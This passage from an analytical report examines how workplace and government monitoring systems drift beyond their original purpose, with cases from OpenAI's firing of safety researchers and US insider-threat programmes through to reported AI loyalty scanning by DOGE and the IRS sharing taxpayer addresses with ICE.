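The three published a letter on 8 October and gave their own accounts of the firings, which Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak said the company told him, verbally but not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had asked to audit the Hugging Face incident. He had been METR's technical contact, and said that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company told her she had accessed an executive's email. By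 her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but nobody did. Balesni said he believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. On 1 September, The Information had published an article on concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. All three denied leaking those concerns to the publication.

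These accounts conflict, and outsiders can't tell which is right without the investigation's findings. OpenAI may have evidence it can't publish without revealing the information it wants to protect or exposing other staff. The dismissed researchers have an interest in how people see their conduct. ABC News does not report what tools the investigators used, so it is unclear whether the leak-tracing ChatGPT or any other monitoring software led to the dismissals.

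Wang's account shows how an accurate access log can mislead. The log would record that she had opened an executive's mailbox, which would look alarming whether she had abused her access or the IT department had failed to act on a request to remove it. Only that request, if investigators looked for it, would point to an innocent explanation.

The letter says that the dismissals and the way the company communicated them have left current employees "afraid to speak". This is the researchers' impression of their former colleagues, not a measurement. If they are right, the fear came from the punishment and the lack of a stated reason, and it would exist even if OpenAI had no monitoring software.

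The three-part test is inconclusive here because the answers to its first two questions are unknown. OpenAI has policies on sensitive information, and enforcing them against someone who broke them would be their intended use, but enforcing them selectively against people who were inconvenient for other reasons would not. Distinguishing the two would require knowing how the company treated other employees who had done similar things. In any case, the security rationale is broad. Within two weeks, OpenAI applied the same concern about sensitive information to a hidden microphone and to conversations with an auditor it had invited in.

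### Workers' data sent to outside companies

Monitoring software can also send information beyond the employer. In 2026, researchers at Vanderbilt University, Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley tested nine widely used monitoring platforms, including Hubstaff, Deputy and Time Doctor 2. They set up each platform as an employer, then logged in as a worker and recorded what the apps sent out. This method is better than reading privacy policies because it captures what the software actually does.

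Bussewitz reports that all nine platforms shared identifying information about workers, such as names and email addresses, with outside companies. The researchers documented 121 instances involving Facebook, Google, Microsoft and the advertising company AppLovin. The apps also sent data on workers' online activity, including internet addresses and device details, to 145 outside domains, one of which belonged to the Russian search company Yandex. A third of the platforms could track a worker's precise location while the app ran in the background or after the shift had ended. Three of the nine required access to a phone's motion sensors before a worker could clock in.

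The test captured what data left the worker's device, but not what the recipients did with it. Some of the transfers may have been routine, since software companies often pay Google or Microsoft for hosting and crash reports, and an app can't use those services without sending them data. It is harder to explain in this way why an advertising company would receive a name and email address. The test also covered popular products, so the result may not hold for the hundreds of others on the market. The tested products are mainly tools for tracking time and shifts, not for catching data thieves.

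Of the 2026 cases, this one comes closest to clear mission creep. Employers installed the software to record hours and activity, and the vendors later transferred workers' data to outside companies without clearly disclosing it. However, the vendors changed the use, and many employers may not have known. An employer could run an open and restrained programme and still have its workers' details end up with an advertising firm.

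An attacker who wants to take over an employee's account can start with a list of names, work email addresses and devices, and each additional company that holds such a list is another place to steal it from. An employer that adopts monitoring to reduce insider threat could therefore make it slightly easier for outsiders to take over its employees' accounts.

### Security departments and organisers

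The best-documented case of a security function being used against organisers involved old-fashioned methods. In June 2021 a court in Versailles fined Ikea's French subsidiary €1 million for spying on staff and gave a former chief executive a suspended prison sentence. Between 2009 and 2012 the company's risk-management department had paid private investigators, who obtained confidential information, some of it from police files, about employees and job applicants, including union members.

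A retailer has good reasons for a department that handles theft and store safety. Investigating the backgrounds of union members is a different purpose, and the company hid it from them. Ikea France therefore meets all three parts of the test, with a court's findings as evidence. The case also shows that mission creep can happen without AI. The investigators charged for each background check, which somewhat limited how many people the company could investigate. Software that searches messages has no comparable cost per person.

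Amazon is a more ambiguous case. In September 2020 it advertised for intelligence analysts in its security operations whose duties would include tracking "labor organizing threats" against the company. After journalists noticed, Amazon withdrew the advertisements and said they had described the job inaccurately. Two months later the news site Motherboard published leaked reports in which Amazon's security staff had recorded union activity at its European warehouses. The company said it maintained security to protect its employees, buildings and stock. A strike can block a warehouse gate, so a security team has some reason to know when one is planned. It has less reason to know who attended the meeting beforehand, but records collected to anticipate strikes can easily reveal that too.

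### From security records to performance management

Employers have used door badges, a security system, to check attendance. Companies issue badges to keep strangers out, and the system records who came in and when. After the pandemic, many companies wanted staff back in the office and already had the data to check. Amazon at first gave managers only anonymous totals, but Business Insider reported in September 2023 that the company had begun showing them individual employees' attendance records. Amazon said this would help managers talk to staff who were not coming in as often as it required.

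The purpose of Amazon's records shifted from controlling entry to enforcing attendance. But Amazon had told employees about the attendance rule and acknowledged the new use of the records, so employees could object to that use, and many did object to the rule. Amazon was more open than Ikea in this respect, though its new use of records affected far more people.

Arianna Anaya, who taught college writing, told Bussewitz she discovered that an administrator had been reading her students' essays, and her comments on them, through the software students used to submit their work. The essays often dealt with abuse, eating disorders and family trauma. A colleague printed out Anaya's comments and criticised her for being too casual with students. Anaya said the college had told staff that students should not know about the access. A few months later, the college did not renew her contract, though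 she doesn't know exactly why.

This is one person's account, and a college has a legitimate interest in how its staff teach. If the account is accurate, it is a case of mission creep in software bought for collecting homework, not for monitoring. Administrators could use it to manage staff performance because it stored everything and they had permission to look.

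## Insider-threat programmes in government workforces

The US government monitors its own workforce under published rules, and auditors check whether agencies follow them, so its programme is easier to trace than any company's. The programme started with classified networks and now also covers employees who don't handle classified information. Official documents show that it covered leakers almost from the start, though critics argue that its purpose expanded from catching spies to catching leakers and then to finding staff who oppose the president. The evidence that anyone has used AI to look for disloyalty is much weaker and mostly secondhand.

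### From WikiLeaks to keystrokes

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents and gave them to WikiLeaks. A government committee then proposed new controls on classified networks, according to the White House, and President Obama adopted them on 7 October 2011. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 13587* (2011), applies to every agency that operates or uses a classified computer network and to everyone who uses one, including contractors. Each agency must run a programme to detect and prevent insider threats. The order mentions monitoring users but leaves the details to a task force led by the attorney general and the director of national intelligence.

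The White House set out the details in November 2012 in its *National Insider Threat Policy* and minimum standards. Agencies had to be able to monitor what people do on all their classified networks. Their security, IT and personnel offices also had to give the insider-threat team access to their files, including polygraph reports, travel records, financial disclosures, print logs, payroll files and disciplinary records. An analyst could then see that an employee who printed an unusual number of documents last week had also reported new debts and received a reprimand.

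The policy also widened the programme's purpose. The 2011 order was about classified information. The policy counts espionage, terrorism, unauthorised disclosure and "the loss or degradation of departmental resources or capabilities" as insider threats. Although the harm must be to the security of the United States, the last category is broad enough to cover a technician who carelessly breaks a server.

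The standards required monitoring only on classified networks. But every employee with a security clearance had to sign an agreement acknowledging that the agency could also monitor unclassified networks and use what it found in criminal, security or administrative proceedings.

CNSSD 504, a February 2014 directive, specified what user activity monitoring should record. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM* (2017) lists five capabilities that every executive agency should have: logging keystrokes, capturing screens, recording the full content of applications such as email and chat, tracking files even after someone renames or moves them, and tying all of this to a named user.

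The insider-threat programme at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had focused on staff with security clearances who disclosed classified information. In January 2017 the secretary, Jeh Johnson, approved expanding it to cover threats from anyone who has or had access to the department's buildings, information, equipment or networks. A later DHS notice describes leaking classified information as "merely one way in which this threat might manifest".

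Approval to extend monitoring to uncleared staff at DHS came well before the privacy safeguards. *DHS Needs to Address Oversight and Program Deficiencies* (2019), by the department's Office of Inspector General, found that DHS was already monitoring cleared headquarters staff on unclassified networks but had not finished the privacy documents it needed for uncleared staff. Government lawyers warned that monitoring uncleared staff without adequate login notices could violate the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. The extension was a clear change of purpose, although an authorised one, and the auditors did not find that it had begun. The department accepted all four of their recommendations.

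### Continuous vetting

User activity monitoring covers what people do on government systems. Vetting is a separate process that determines whether to trust them with a job or a clearance, and it draws on records from outside the office. Investigators used to re-examine cleared staff only every few years, so an employee's arrest or serious debt could go unchecked until the next review. Continuous vetting replaces these reviews with automated record checks that raise an alert when something changes.

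By 2014, officials were planning to search government, financial and other databases for signs of risk among people with security clearances, according to an Associated Press report recounted in The Dissenter's *Elon Musk's DOGE Reportedly Installed AI To Root Out 'Disloyal' Government Employees*. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told Congress that he wanted a way to monitor these people's electronic behaviour "on the job as well as off the job".

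The government began continuous vetting with staff in national security positions, then extended it to "public trust" posts, which carry moderate or high risk but involve no classified work. It plans to offer continuous vetting for low-risk jobs during fiscal year 2027 and to have the whole vetted workforce enrolled by September 2028. For most of these people, the purpose is closer to checking that public employees are honest and fit for their jobs, since it can't be to protect secrets. In June 2026 the government's personnel office issued a regulation that clarifies how agencies may evaluate concerns about honesty and fitness throughout a person's federal career.

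Enrollment in continuous vetting is behind schedule. GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025) notes that the Performance Accountability Council, which runs the reform, reported in January 2025 that it was on track to enroll all public-trust staff by that October. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) shows that only 54% were enrolled by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, along with 78% of the vetted workforce as a whole. The council rated its own progress on managing risk "Poor". At the end of June 2026, the agency that does most vetting stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions. Some public-trust employees may therefore have neither periodic nor continuous checks until their agencies enroll them.

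Alerts also create work for investigators. The vetting agency's backlog rose from 101,000 to 121,000 cases in one quarter, partly because of follow-up on continuous-vetting alerts. The council does not report how many alerts turned out to be serious, so it is unclear how much of this extra work improved security.

### Safeguards for staff and whistleblowers

The 2011 order bans agencies from using the programme to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect, but it states that it creates no right enforceable against the government in court. An employee who believed the programme had targeted her for reporting wrongdoing would have to rely on the whistleblower laws. For classified information, those laws protect reports to inspectors general and Congress, but not to journalists.

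The minimum standards also require agencies to consult lawyers and civil liberties officials, limit access to the data to insider-threat staff who need it, and keep a record of each case. Agencies must tell employees how the rules protect them against unnecessary monitoring, including retaliation for whistleblowing. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Full Operating Capability* sets the programme an aim of helping troubled employees before a crisis so that they can keep their jobs.

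Most of these rules limit what officials may do with the data but do much less to limit what the software collects. Software that logs keystrokes and captures screens will record an employee's message to an inspector general along with everything else she types, so her protection depends on how analysts treat that record.

It also depends on the inspectors general. Just Security's *What U.S. Federal Employees Should Know About Workplace Surveillance* notes that President Trump fired more than a dozen of them. Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* found that inspectors general in Cabinet departments issued 25% fewer investigative reports in the first half of fiscal year 2026 than their average for 2020 to 2024.

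### What auditors found

Many agencies took years to build what the rules required. In 2015 GAO examined six parts of the Defense Department and found that only three had established a baseline of normal activity. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2015) reported that the military services were not yet fully meeting the minimum standards.

The Energy Department, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, was slower still. It started its programme in 2014, but GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023) found seven required measures still missing more than eight years later, even though independent reviewers had made nearly 50 findings and recommendations. Defense One (2023) reports that the concerns included how the department monitored users on its classified networks. Part of the problem was that the official in charge of the programme worked in one office while another analysed and responded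 to incidents. By May 2026 the department had carried out five of GAO's seven recommendations.

The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *The Board Needs a More Robust Insider Risk Management Program* (July 2026) concluded that the Federal Reserve Board does not effectively identify insider risks. The Board has no process for identifying its most critical assets, even though foreign adversaries want its economic information.

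These findings complicate the arguments of both supporters and critics. An agency that can't monitor all its classified networks is poorly protected against spies, but it would also struggle to watch its whole staff for signs of disloyalty. The audits mainly test compliance with the standards, and a fully compliant agency could still miss a thief. Better measures of performance are hard to find. According to ClearanceJobs, a GAO review of seven agencies that account for more than 90% of people with clearances found that much of the data on how quickly and effectively the clearance system works was incomplete, inaccurate or both.

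### Insiders caught and missed

The known cases show what kinds of evidence help, but they can't be used to calculate a detection rate. In 2017 the National Security Agency learned that a news site had obtained one of its classified reports. The agency found that six people had printed the report, and that only one of them, a contractor named Reality Winner, had email contact with the site from a work computer. The email was about a podcast, not the leak. Winner later pleaded guilty. The agency began searching only after the report had leaked, which is also when OpenAI's reported leak-tracing tool is used, but the print log narrowed the search to six people almost immediately.

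Edward Snowden's case, the best-known one of an insider whom the government missed, is a weak test of how a finished insider-threat programme would perform. He left the country with National Security Agency documents in May 2013, the same month agencies reached their 180-day deadline for setting up such programmes.

The failure to stop Jack Teixeira is harder to excuse because his superiors had already warned him about taking notes on classified intelligence. Teixeira, a member of the Air National Guard, shared classified documents on the chat platform Discord for months before the FBI arrested him in April 2023. More monitoring software would not have prevented this failure, because people had seen the warning signs and failed to act on them.

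In May 2025 the authorities arrested Nathan Laatsch, an IT specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division. Nextgov's *From trusted insider to threat* (2025), an opinion piece, reports that he allegedly tried to pass handwritten notes based on top-secret material to someone he believed was a foreign agent. Keystroke logs don't record handwriting, though screen captures might show what he was reading. Laatsch also had the technical knowledge to exploit the systems meant to detect him. His arrest shows that the government can catch such a person, but also that it needs to monitor the people who run the monitoring.

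### From spies to leakers

In June 2013 Jonathan Landay and Marisa Taylor of McClatchy Newspapers reported that the programme treated leaks to the press as aid to the enemy. They had obtained the unpublished 2012 policy and other internal documents. Reason (2013) quotes one from the Defense Department that calls leaking "tantamount to aiding the enemies of the United States". It also notes that the programme had reached agencies with little connection to national security, such as the Peace Corps and the Department of Education.

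The government then released the policy, which confirmed part of McClatchy's report. The Federation of American Scientists' *Insider Threat Policy Equates Leakers, Spies, Terrorists* (2013) points out that grouping leakers with spies and terrorists allows agencies to use spy-hunters and counterterrorism specialists against suspected leakers. The office that released the policy described its purpose as countering employees who may threaten national security.

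The spread to civilian agencies is weaker evidence of mission creep, because the rules apply to any agency with access to classified information, even if few of its staff have clearances. A programme at the Peace Corps therefore follows from the original design. Current and former officials warned McClatchy that the programme could also make it easier to suppress unclassified information and lead to investigations of loyal staff.

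More than one administration has been concerned about employees' political beliefs. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, DHS spent a year reviewing extremism among its staff. FEDagent's *DHS Internal Review of Domestic Extremism Reveals Flaws in Oversight, Training* reports that the review identified five employees who had engaged in domestic extremism, but that the department had no standard definition of the term. A violent employee is an insider threat, but without a definition officials could also label someone an extremist for holding unpopular opinions.

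In 2025 officials began to describe leaking and disloyalty as the same problem. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, referred two alleged leakers for prosecution that April. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2025) quotes her calling them "deep-state criminals" who wanted to undermine the president's agenda. This political explanation was new, but such referrals are common after leaks of classified information, whatever the motive.

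Gabbard had also announced the firing of more than 100 intelligence officers after some staff used a classified chat system to discuss sexual topics and gender transition surgery. Government Executive (2025) reports that City Journal, a conservative magazine, had first exposed the chats, so the case did not become public through monitoring software. Any employer might object to sexual conversations on a work system, but this is the best-documented recent case of officials using messages from a secure network built for exchanging intelligence to punish something other than leaking or spying.

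### The reports about DOGE

Most of the claims about AI concern the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk. On 8 April 2025, Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say* reported that Trump appointees had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that DOGE was using AI to monitor Microsoft Teams and other software for language hostile to Trump or Musk. Two unnamed people described what the appointees had said, and a third familiar with the agency gave a similar account.

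Reuters could not confirm that the AI was in use. The White House, DOGE and Musk did not respond to its questions. The EPA later acknowledged it was looking at AI to improve efficiency, but said it was not using AI "as it makes personnel decisions in concert ...". It did not directly say whether anyone was using AI to read staff messages.

Further reporting that month added more witnesses but no proof of the tool.

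Berg and Gedeon interviewed more than two dozen federal employees for *Federal Workers Fear Musk's 'Efficiency' Agency Is Using AI to Spy*, an article for the Guardian and the newsletter What a Day. One EPA employee said managers had told staff at a meeting that DOGE was scanning the agency's communications for criticism of Musk, DOGE or Trump. An association of state water officials warned its staff by email that an AI tool was analysing their calls and meetings with the EPA.

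The EPA called this "fake news" and denied monitoring or transcribing phone calls, meetings or calendar entries. The denial did not mention emails or chat messages. The White House said none of the story was true.

The accounts of loyalty scanning at the EPA all depend on what managers said or had heard. Several people may be repeating one original claim, so the number of accounts is weaker evidence than it seems. The water officials' email also mentions an AI notetaker listed as a meeting participant, but many companies use such software just to take minutes. The appointees may have described a real system or exaggerated to frighten staff.

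Advocacy groups tried to settle the question with public records requests. EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation, asked the EPA, the Department of Veterans Affairs and DOGE which systems they were using. Democracy Forward, a legal group that opposes many of the administration's policies, sent dozens of requests to more than ten agencies and said it was still waiting for a meaningful response. No published record has yet confirmed that DOGE used AI to search for disloyal staff.

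### Keystrokes at the State Department

Evidence of monitoring is stronger at the State Department. Berg and Gedeon report that in February 2025 IT staff warned some employees that they were installing monitoring software. One employee supplied images showing that the software had recorded their keystrokes.

The images support the claim that the software existed, but not the fear that officials were using it to test loyalty. Federal rules had called for keystroke monitoring since 2014, so the department could have installed it for ordinary security reasons. A spokesperson denied monitoring staff "for loyalty or for other ridiculous purposes" and said the department's aim was to protect national security. Evidence of mission creep would have to show what officials searched for or how they used the results.

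A former employee of the US Agency for International Development described seeing the acting administrator appear in a group chat with more than 40 contractors. The account is firsthand, but it involves no AI.

Staff changed their behaviour without knowing which reports were true. A Veterans Affairs employee told CNN (2025) that they had stopped reading news sites on a work computer at lunch. State Department employees ran water to mask their conversations, and staff at the development agency moved to Signal and WhatsApp. These are anecdotes from a period of mass layoffs, so employees' fear of losing their jobs may explain much of the reaction. The move to private apps could also weaken security, because an agency can't look for leaks in conversations it has no record of.

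### The intelligence director's task force

In April 2025 Gabbard announced the Director's Initiatives Group, whose stated work included "rooting out deep-seeded politicization" and exposing leaks, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Director's Initiatives Group (DIG)*. That July the Washington Post reported that the group had asked for large quantities of emails and chat logs from the CIA, the National Security Agency and other intelligence agencies. The group reportedly planned to use AI to find staff working against the administration's agenda.

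Marcus notes in *Tulsi Gabbard demanding access to intel agency emails* that the Post relied on unnamed insiders and that the effort had not succeeded at the time. The insiders also objected that a single collection of messages from several spy agencies would be a valuable target for foreign intelligence services. A spokesperson for Gabbard disputed the report and said her team was ending the "politicization and weaponization of intelligence against Americans". In a letter published by Rep. Lofgren's office (2025), House Democrats asked the intelligence community's inspector general about the requests.

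Gabbard has since closed the group. Reuters' *Trump's spy chief Gabbard winds down intelligence task force* (2026) reports that she reassigned its members and described it as a temporary effort. Her office had missed a January deadline to give Congress a classified report on the group's leadership, staffing and hiring. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had said he suspected a "witch hunt" for disloyal officers but gave no specific evidence.

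Two sources told Reuters that the group had wrongly linked a federal security worker to the pipe bombs planted in Washington on the eve of the Capitol attack. Gabbard's office denied making a mistake and said it had a legal duty to pass on a whistleblower's allegation. By mid-2026 the government listed Jay Clayton as director of national intelligence. Reuters' account of the group's closure does not mention whether it ever obtained the emails and chat logs.

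## Anti-fraud data systems and their later uses

Unlike insider-threat programmes, which cover people who chose to work for the government, anti-fraud systems cover almost everyone who pays tax or claims a benefit. They work best when agencies can compare one another's records. Since 2025 the US government has told its agencies to share far more data in the name of fraud control. Immigration officers have also obtained records that people gave to tax and health agencies, though only some of those transfers grew out of the anti-fraud effort.

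### Why fraud control joins databases

A state agency that has only a claimant's application and its own files can't tell that he has also claimed unemployment benefits in four other states under the same Social Security number. Detecting this requires comparing the states' records. The US Labor Department's inspector general made such comparisons for the pandemic years and in 2022 reported $45.6 billion in potentially fraudulent unemployment payments. The recipients had filed in several states, used the Social Security numbers of dead people or federal prisoners, or applied from suspicious email addresses.

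Checking a payment before it is made also saves an agency from having to find the recipient, prove that the payment was wrong and collect money that may already have been spent. In December 2023 the US Treasury gained temporary access to the Social Security Administration's full file of deaths, and it reported preventing or recovering more than $31 million in the first five months. That is tiny next to GAO's estimate of federal fraud losses, but it came from adding a single list. Honest claimants can benefit as well, because a check against existing records can replace paperwork.

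Checks before payment have to cover everyone who is due money, and cost favours running them through a central system. If *n* agencies each compare records directly with all the others, the number of separate arrangements is:

*n* × (*n* − 1) / 2

Ten agencies that share data directly with one another would need 45 arrangements, each with its own legal agreement and data format. If they all connect to one hub, they need ten. The hub also makes later uses easier, because a new user can reach all ten agencies' records through one connection.

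An agency can often check a claim without copying anyone's records. It can send a question, such as whether a person has died, and get back a yes or no that is of little use for anything else. If the agency copies the whole file, its staff can search it years later for other purposes, including ones unrelated to fraud.

### What the American orders allow

President Trump signed Executive Order 14243, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*, on 20 March 2025. It requires agency heads to give designated officials "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records, data and software systems so that they can identify and eliminate waste, fraud and abuse. Agencies may share and consolidate those records, and they had 30 days to rescind or change any guidance that hindered this. The order also gives the labor secretary all unemployment data and payment records, including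 those the department's inspector general already had.

The order also requires "unfettered access to comprehensive data" from every state programme that receives federal money, even if a private company holds the data. It allows access to federal records only for work on waste, fraud and abuse, but the clause on state records names no purpose and gives access to "the Federal Government" in general. The order's title and opening section are about fraud, and a White House fact sheet presents the whole order as a way to stop it, so an official could read the same limit into the state clause. Still, the clause itself doesn't restrict what an official may do with a state's records after obtaining them.

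The order's main instructions apply only as far as the law permits, and it doesn't mention AI or any particular method of analysis. The watchdog group POGO argues that the order goes against good data-security practice and serves deportation goals at the expense of privacy. The order never mentions immigration, so the criticism about deportation depends on what agencies did with it afterwards. A later president could revoke the order, which may be why *H.R. 6749* (Houchin, 2025) proposed writing it into law.

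A year later, on 16 March 2026, Executive Order 14395, published in the Federal Register as *Establishing the Task Force To Eliminate Fraud* (2026), created a task force to lead the work under the president's "direct supervision and control". The vice president chairs it, and the president's homeland security adviser is its senior adviser. Its members come from the departments that pay benefits and from the Treasury, Justice and Homeland Security departments. Each agency that runs a benefit programme must supply any information about it that the task force considers relevant, as far as the law allows, but the order does not give the task force direct access to the agencies' databases.

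Much of the order covers ordinary fraud control, such as proof of identity and checks before payment. It also calls for "cross-program risk indicators", warning signs that carry over from one programme to another. For example, a childcare provider suspended for false invoices might face extra checks when it billed a food programme. The task force can consider using private contractors to detect fraud, but this order doesn't mention AI either.

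There is a good case for linking data across programmes. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Order 14395* notes that nearly 50 people have been convicted of fraudulently obtaining almost $250 million from a federal child nutrition programme during the pandemic. In Minnesota, fraudsters opened fake meal sites and claimed payment for millions of meals that nobody served. According to the order, prosecutors also charged one of the defendants with submitting false claims to an autism programme. An analyst who could see both sets of claims might have become suspicious sooner.

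However, the order ties fraud to immigration and elections from its first page. It accuses some public officials of steering welfare to migrants to gain political power, and it tells the task force to promote data sharing between benefit agencies and law enforcement. If an agency used benefit records to check claimants' immigration status, it would be hard to call that mission creep, because the order's stated purpose already includes such checks. But the order does not say that officials may use the same records to find and deport people.

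The Justice Department's National Fraud Enforcement Division, which Trump announced in January 2026, handles the prosecutions. Its mandate covers fraud against businesses, charities and private citizens as well as federal benefits fraud. The department's *About the National Fraud Enforcement Division* mentions "advanced data-driven investigative techniques" and "state-of-the-art tools" but does not identify any database or software, so readers cannot tell from this description whose records the division analyses or how.

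The department had been more specific in June 2025, when it announced a Health Care Fraud Data Fusion Center. Analysts from the department, the FBI and the health department's inspector general were to use cloud computing, AI and advanced analytics to spot new billing schemes. The department linked the centre to the order on information silos. Such a centre mainly looks for dishonest clinics and suppliers, but their bills also contain patients' diagnoses and treatments.

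### How the tax agency matched 1.28 million names

Tax records are a good way to find people because the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) holds an address for almost everyone who files a return. Those filers include many immigrants in the country unlawfully, who can file with a taxpayer number that the IRS issues to people without a Social Security number.

Congress had tried to prevent other agencies from exploiting these records. It passed the Tax Reform Act of 1976 after the Nixon White House had tried to harass people on its "enemies list". Section 6103 of the tax code makes tax information confidential by default, then lists exceptions. One lets the IRS give certain information to officials who are "personally and directly engaged" in a criminal investigation that has nothing to do with tax. The official must make a written request that gives:

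- the taxpayer's name and address
- the tax years in question
- the law under which the official is investigating
- the reason the information is relevant

For years the IRS told its staff that a request for an address alone was invalid. That changed on 7 April 2025, when the Treasury and Homeland Security departments signed an agreement that the IRS's chief privacy officer, Walters (2025), in *Declaration of Kathleen Evey Walters*, filed in court the same day. It allowed Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) to request the last known addresses of people under criminal investigation, for example for failing to leave after a final removal order. The agreement led the acting head of the IRS to resign, according to Hussein (2026), in *The IRS turned over confidential taxpayer info to ICE 'approximately 42,695 times.'*

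On paper, the agreement had strict safeguards. The IRS would review each request for completeness and validity. ICE had to log every later disclosure and tell the IRS if it used the data for AI.

The IRS did not carry out the reviews it had promised. ICE requested the addresses of about 1.28 million people in a single file, and on 7 August 2025 the IRS supplied 47,289 of them, or 3.7%. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) reports that, for most of those people, software compared the first name, last name and Social Security number in ICE's file with the name and taxpayer number in the IRS's records. If they matched, the IRS released the latest address it had for that person.

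The software never compared the address ICE supplied with the one the IRS held. ICE only had to enter a five- or nine-digit number in the address field in place of a postal code. *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (Raymond, 2026) reports that the number did not have to be a real code. Some entries had no street name, and some read "Unknown Address".

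None of this required AI. Matching a name and a number is a sensible way to identify the right person, and probably more reliable than matching an address that may be out of date. But the law also requires the address, which makes it harder for an agency to use tax records as a directory of where people live.

A single ICE employee received all the results. The government argued that an investigation can begin with "a high-level view of agency data", and that an employee working at that level still meets the law's test. That reasonably describes how an analyst might begin, but it is harder to apply to a request covering 1.28 million people. At one minute per person, one employee would need more than ten years of full-time work to review them all.

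### What the courts decided about tax data

Two unions, a small-business association and a non-profit that gives tax advice to people on low incomes sued the IRS over its policy of sharing information with ICE. In *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025), Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the policy on 21 November 2025. She barred the IRS from giving ICE any more information under the legal exception it had relied on unless it complied strictly with the law. She read the law to mean that an employee who merely passes information to colleagues is not "personally and directly engaged" in their investigations.

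That order could not affect the addresses ICE already had. So on 5 February 2026 a second judge, Indira Talwani in Massachusetts, barred ICE and its parent department from viewing, copying or using them. She also told ICE to give her ruling to the employee whose computer held the data, as FindLaw reports.

Six days later the IRS admitted that it had answered some requests with incomplete addresses. Its chief risk officer, Dottie Romo, estimated that this affected fewer than 5% of the 47,289 people, or at most about 2,400. On 26 February Kollar-Kotelly found that the IRS had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times".

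The judge's figure is much higher than Romo's because it includes everyone whom the IRS matched by name and taxpayer number, about 90% of the total. The judge counted all of them because the IRS had not first established in any of those cases that ICE had supplied the taxpayer's address. Romo counted only the entries where the address was visibly deficient. Neither figure measures how many people the IRS misidentified or how many ICE later arrested.

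The government's reading of the statute had won in a separate case two days before that finding. Immigrant groups had argued that section 6103 never allows the IRS to release an address by itself. Senior Judge Edwards (2026) rejected this argument for the federal appeals court in Washington in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, based on the statute's definitions. Anything the IRS holds about a person's return is "return information". The part that the taxpayer supplied is "taxpayer return information", which this exception does not cover. An address would normally be protected as part of that category, but under the statute, a taxpayer's identity, which includes a mailing address, does not count as taxpayer return information for this exception. The IRS may therefore release addresses in response to a valid request.

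The government also argues that disclosure is mandatory. According to Thomson Reuters, the government stressed in its brief in the Massachusetts appeal that the IRS "shall disclose" the information once it receives a valid request, with no need for a court order. This argument is serious because Congress wrote the exception, and officials who enforce a criminal law are entitled to use the tools Congress gave them.

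On 8 September 2026 a different panel of the same appeals court nevertheless upheld Kollar-Kotelly's order. The two decisions are compatible because Edwards had considered only whether the agreement was lawful as written and expressly declined to rule on what the agencies did after signing it. The September panel examined the procedure they used and found it probably unlawful, because the IRS did not require ICE to supply an address and did not limit the results to people working on the investigations. Judge Cornelia Pillard dismissed the complaint that this hampered law enforcement as "a gripe with Congress, not the court". FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* reports that the judges also warned officials that they could face civil and criminal penalties for wilfully disclosing such data unlawfully.

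These rulings are all preliminary and apply only while the cases continue. Talwani's order is also under appeal. Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing* reports that at a hearing on 7 October, the judges repeatedly suggested the government's argument could let it target almost anyone's tax returns. No decision has been reported since. For now, the IRS can still answer a properly documented request about a particular suspect, but it can't run ICE's list through its database as it did in 2025.

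### Medicaid and food-aid records

Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, is more closely connected to fraud control. In 2025 the federal agency that runs it asked several states for detailed enrollee records, for a review of whether federal money was paying for the care of immigrants who did not qualify. California, Illinois and Washington state cover some of these immigrants with their own money, so a federal auditor had a legitimate reason to check that the states were billing the federal government only for care it covers.

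In June 2025 the Associated Press reported that the health department had given such records to the Department of Homeland Security over the objections of Medicaid officials. A month later the AP reported an agreement that gave ICE access to a database of 79 million enrollees, including their home addresses, so that it could locate people.

Twenty states sued. Judge Vince Chhabria in California blocked the use of the states' data for immigration enforcement in August 2025, mainly because the agencies had abandoned a long-standing policy without properly explaining why. After the agencies published an explanation, he partly lifted the block in late December. He let ICE obtain basic details such as addresses and dates of birth for people in the country unlawfully, because immigration law gives it access to information about where non-citizens live. He continued to block the sharing of medical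 records and of data about citizens and lawful permanent residents.

The food-aid dispute comes from Executive Order 14243. In May 2025 the Agriculture Department cited the order when it told states to hand over the names, Social Security numbers, addresses and benefit histories of everyone who had received food stamps since January 2020. It wanted to find people who were ineligible or were claiming in more than one state, which a single state can't detect on its own. More than half of the states complied.

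Twenty-one states and the District of Columbia sued instead. They pointed out that federal law allows food-stamp records to be disclosed mainly for running and policing the programme, while the department's own notice allowed it to share them with other law-enforcement bodies. In October 2025, Judge Maxine Chesney sided with the states and barred the department from penalising them for refusing to hand over the records. The task-force order describes the lawsuit as an attempt to stop the government from "even conducting a basic review" of eligibility. That is unfair to the states, which objected largely to what the department might do with the data after the review. But a national check for duplicate claims needs data from every state, so their refusal leaves it incomplete.

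### Which transfers came from fraud control

The legal basis for each transfer shows whether it is a case of mission creep from fraud control.

| Records | Purpose for which the agency held or sought them | Basis for the transfer | Mission creep from fraud control? |
|---|---|---|---|
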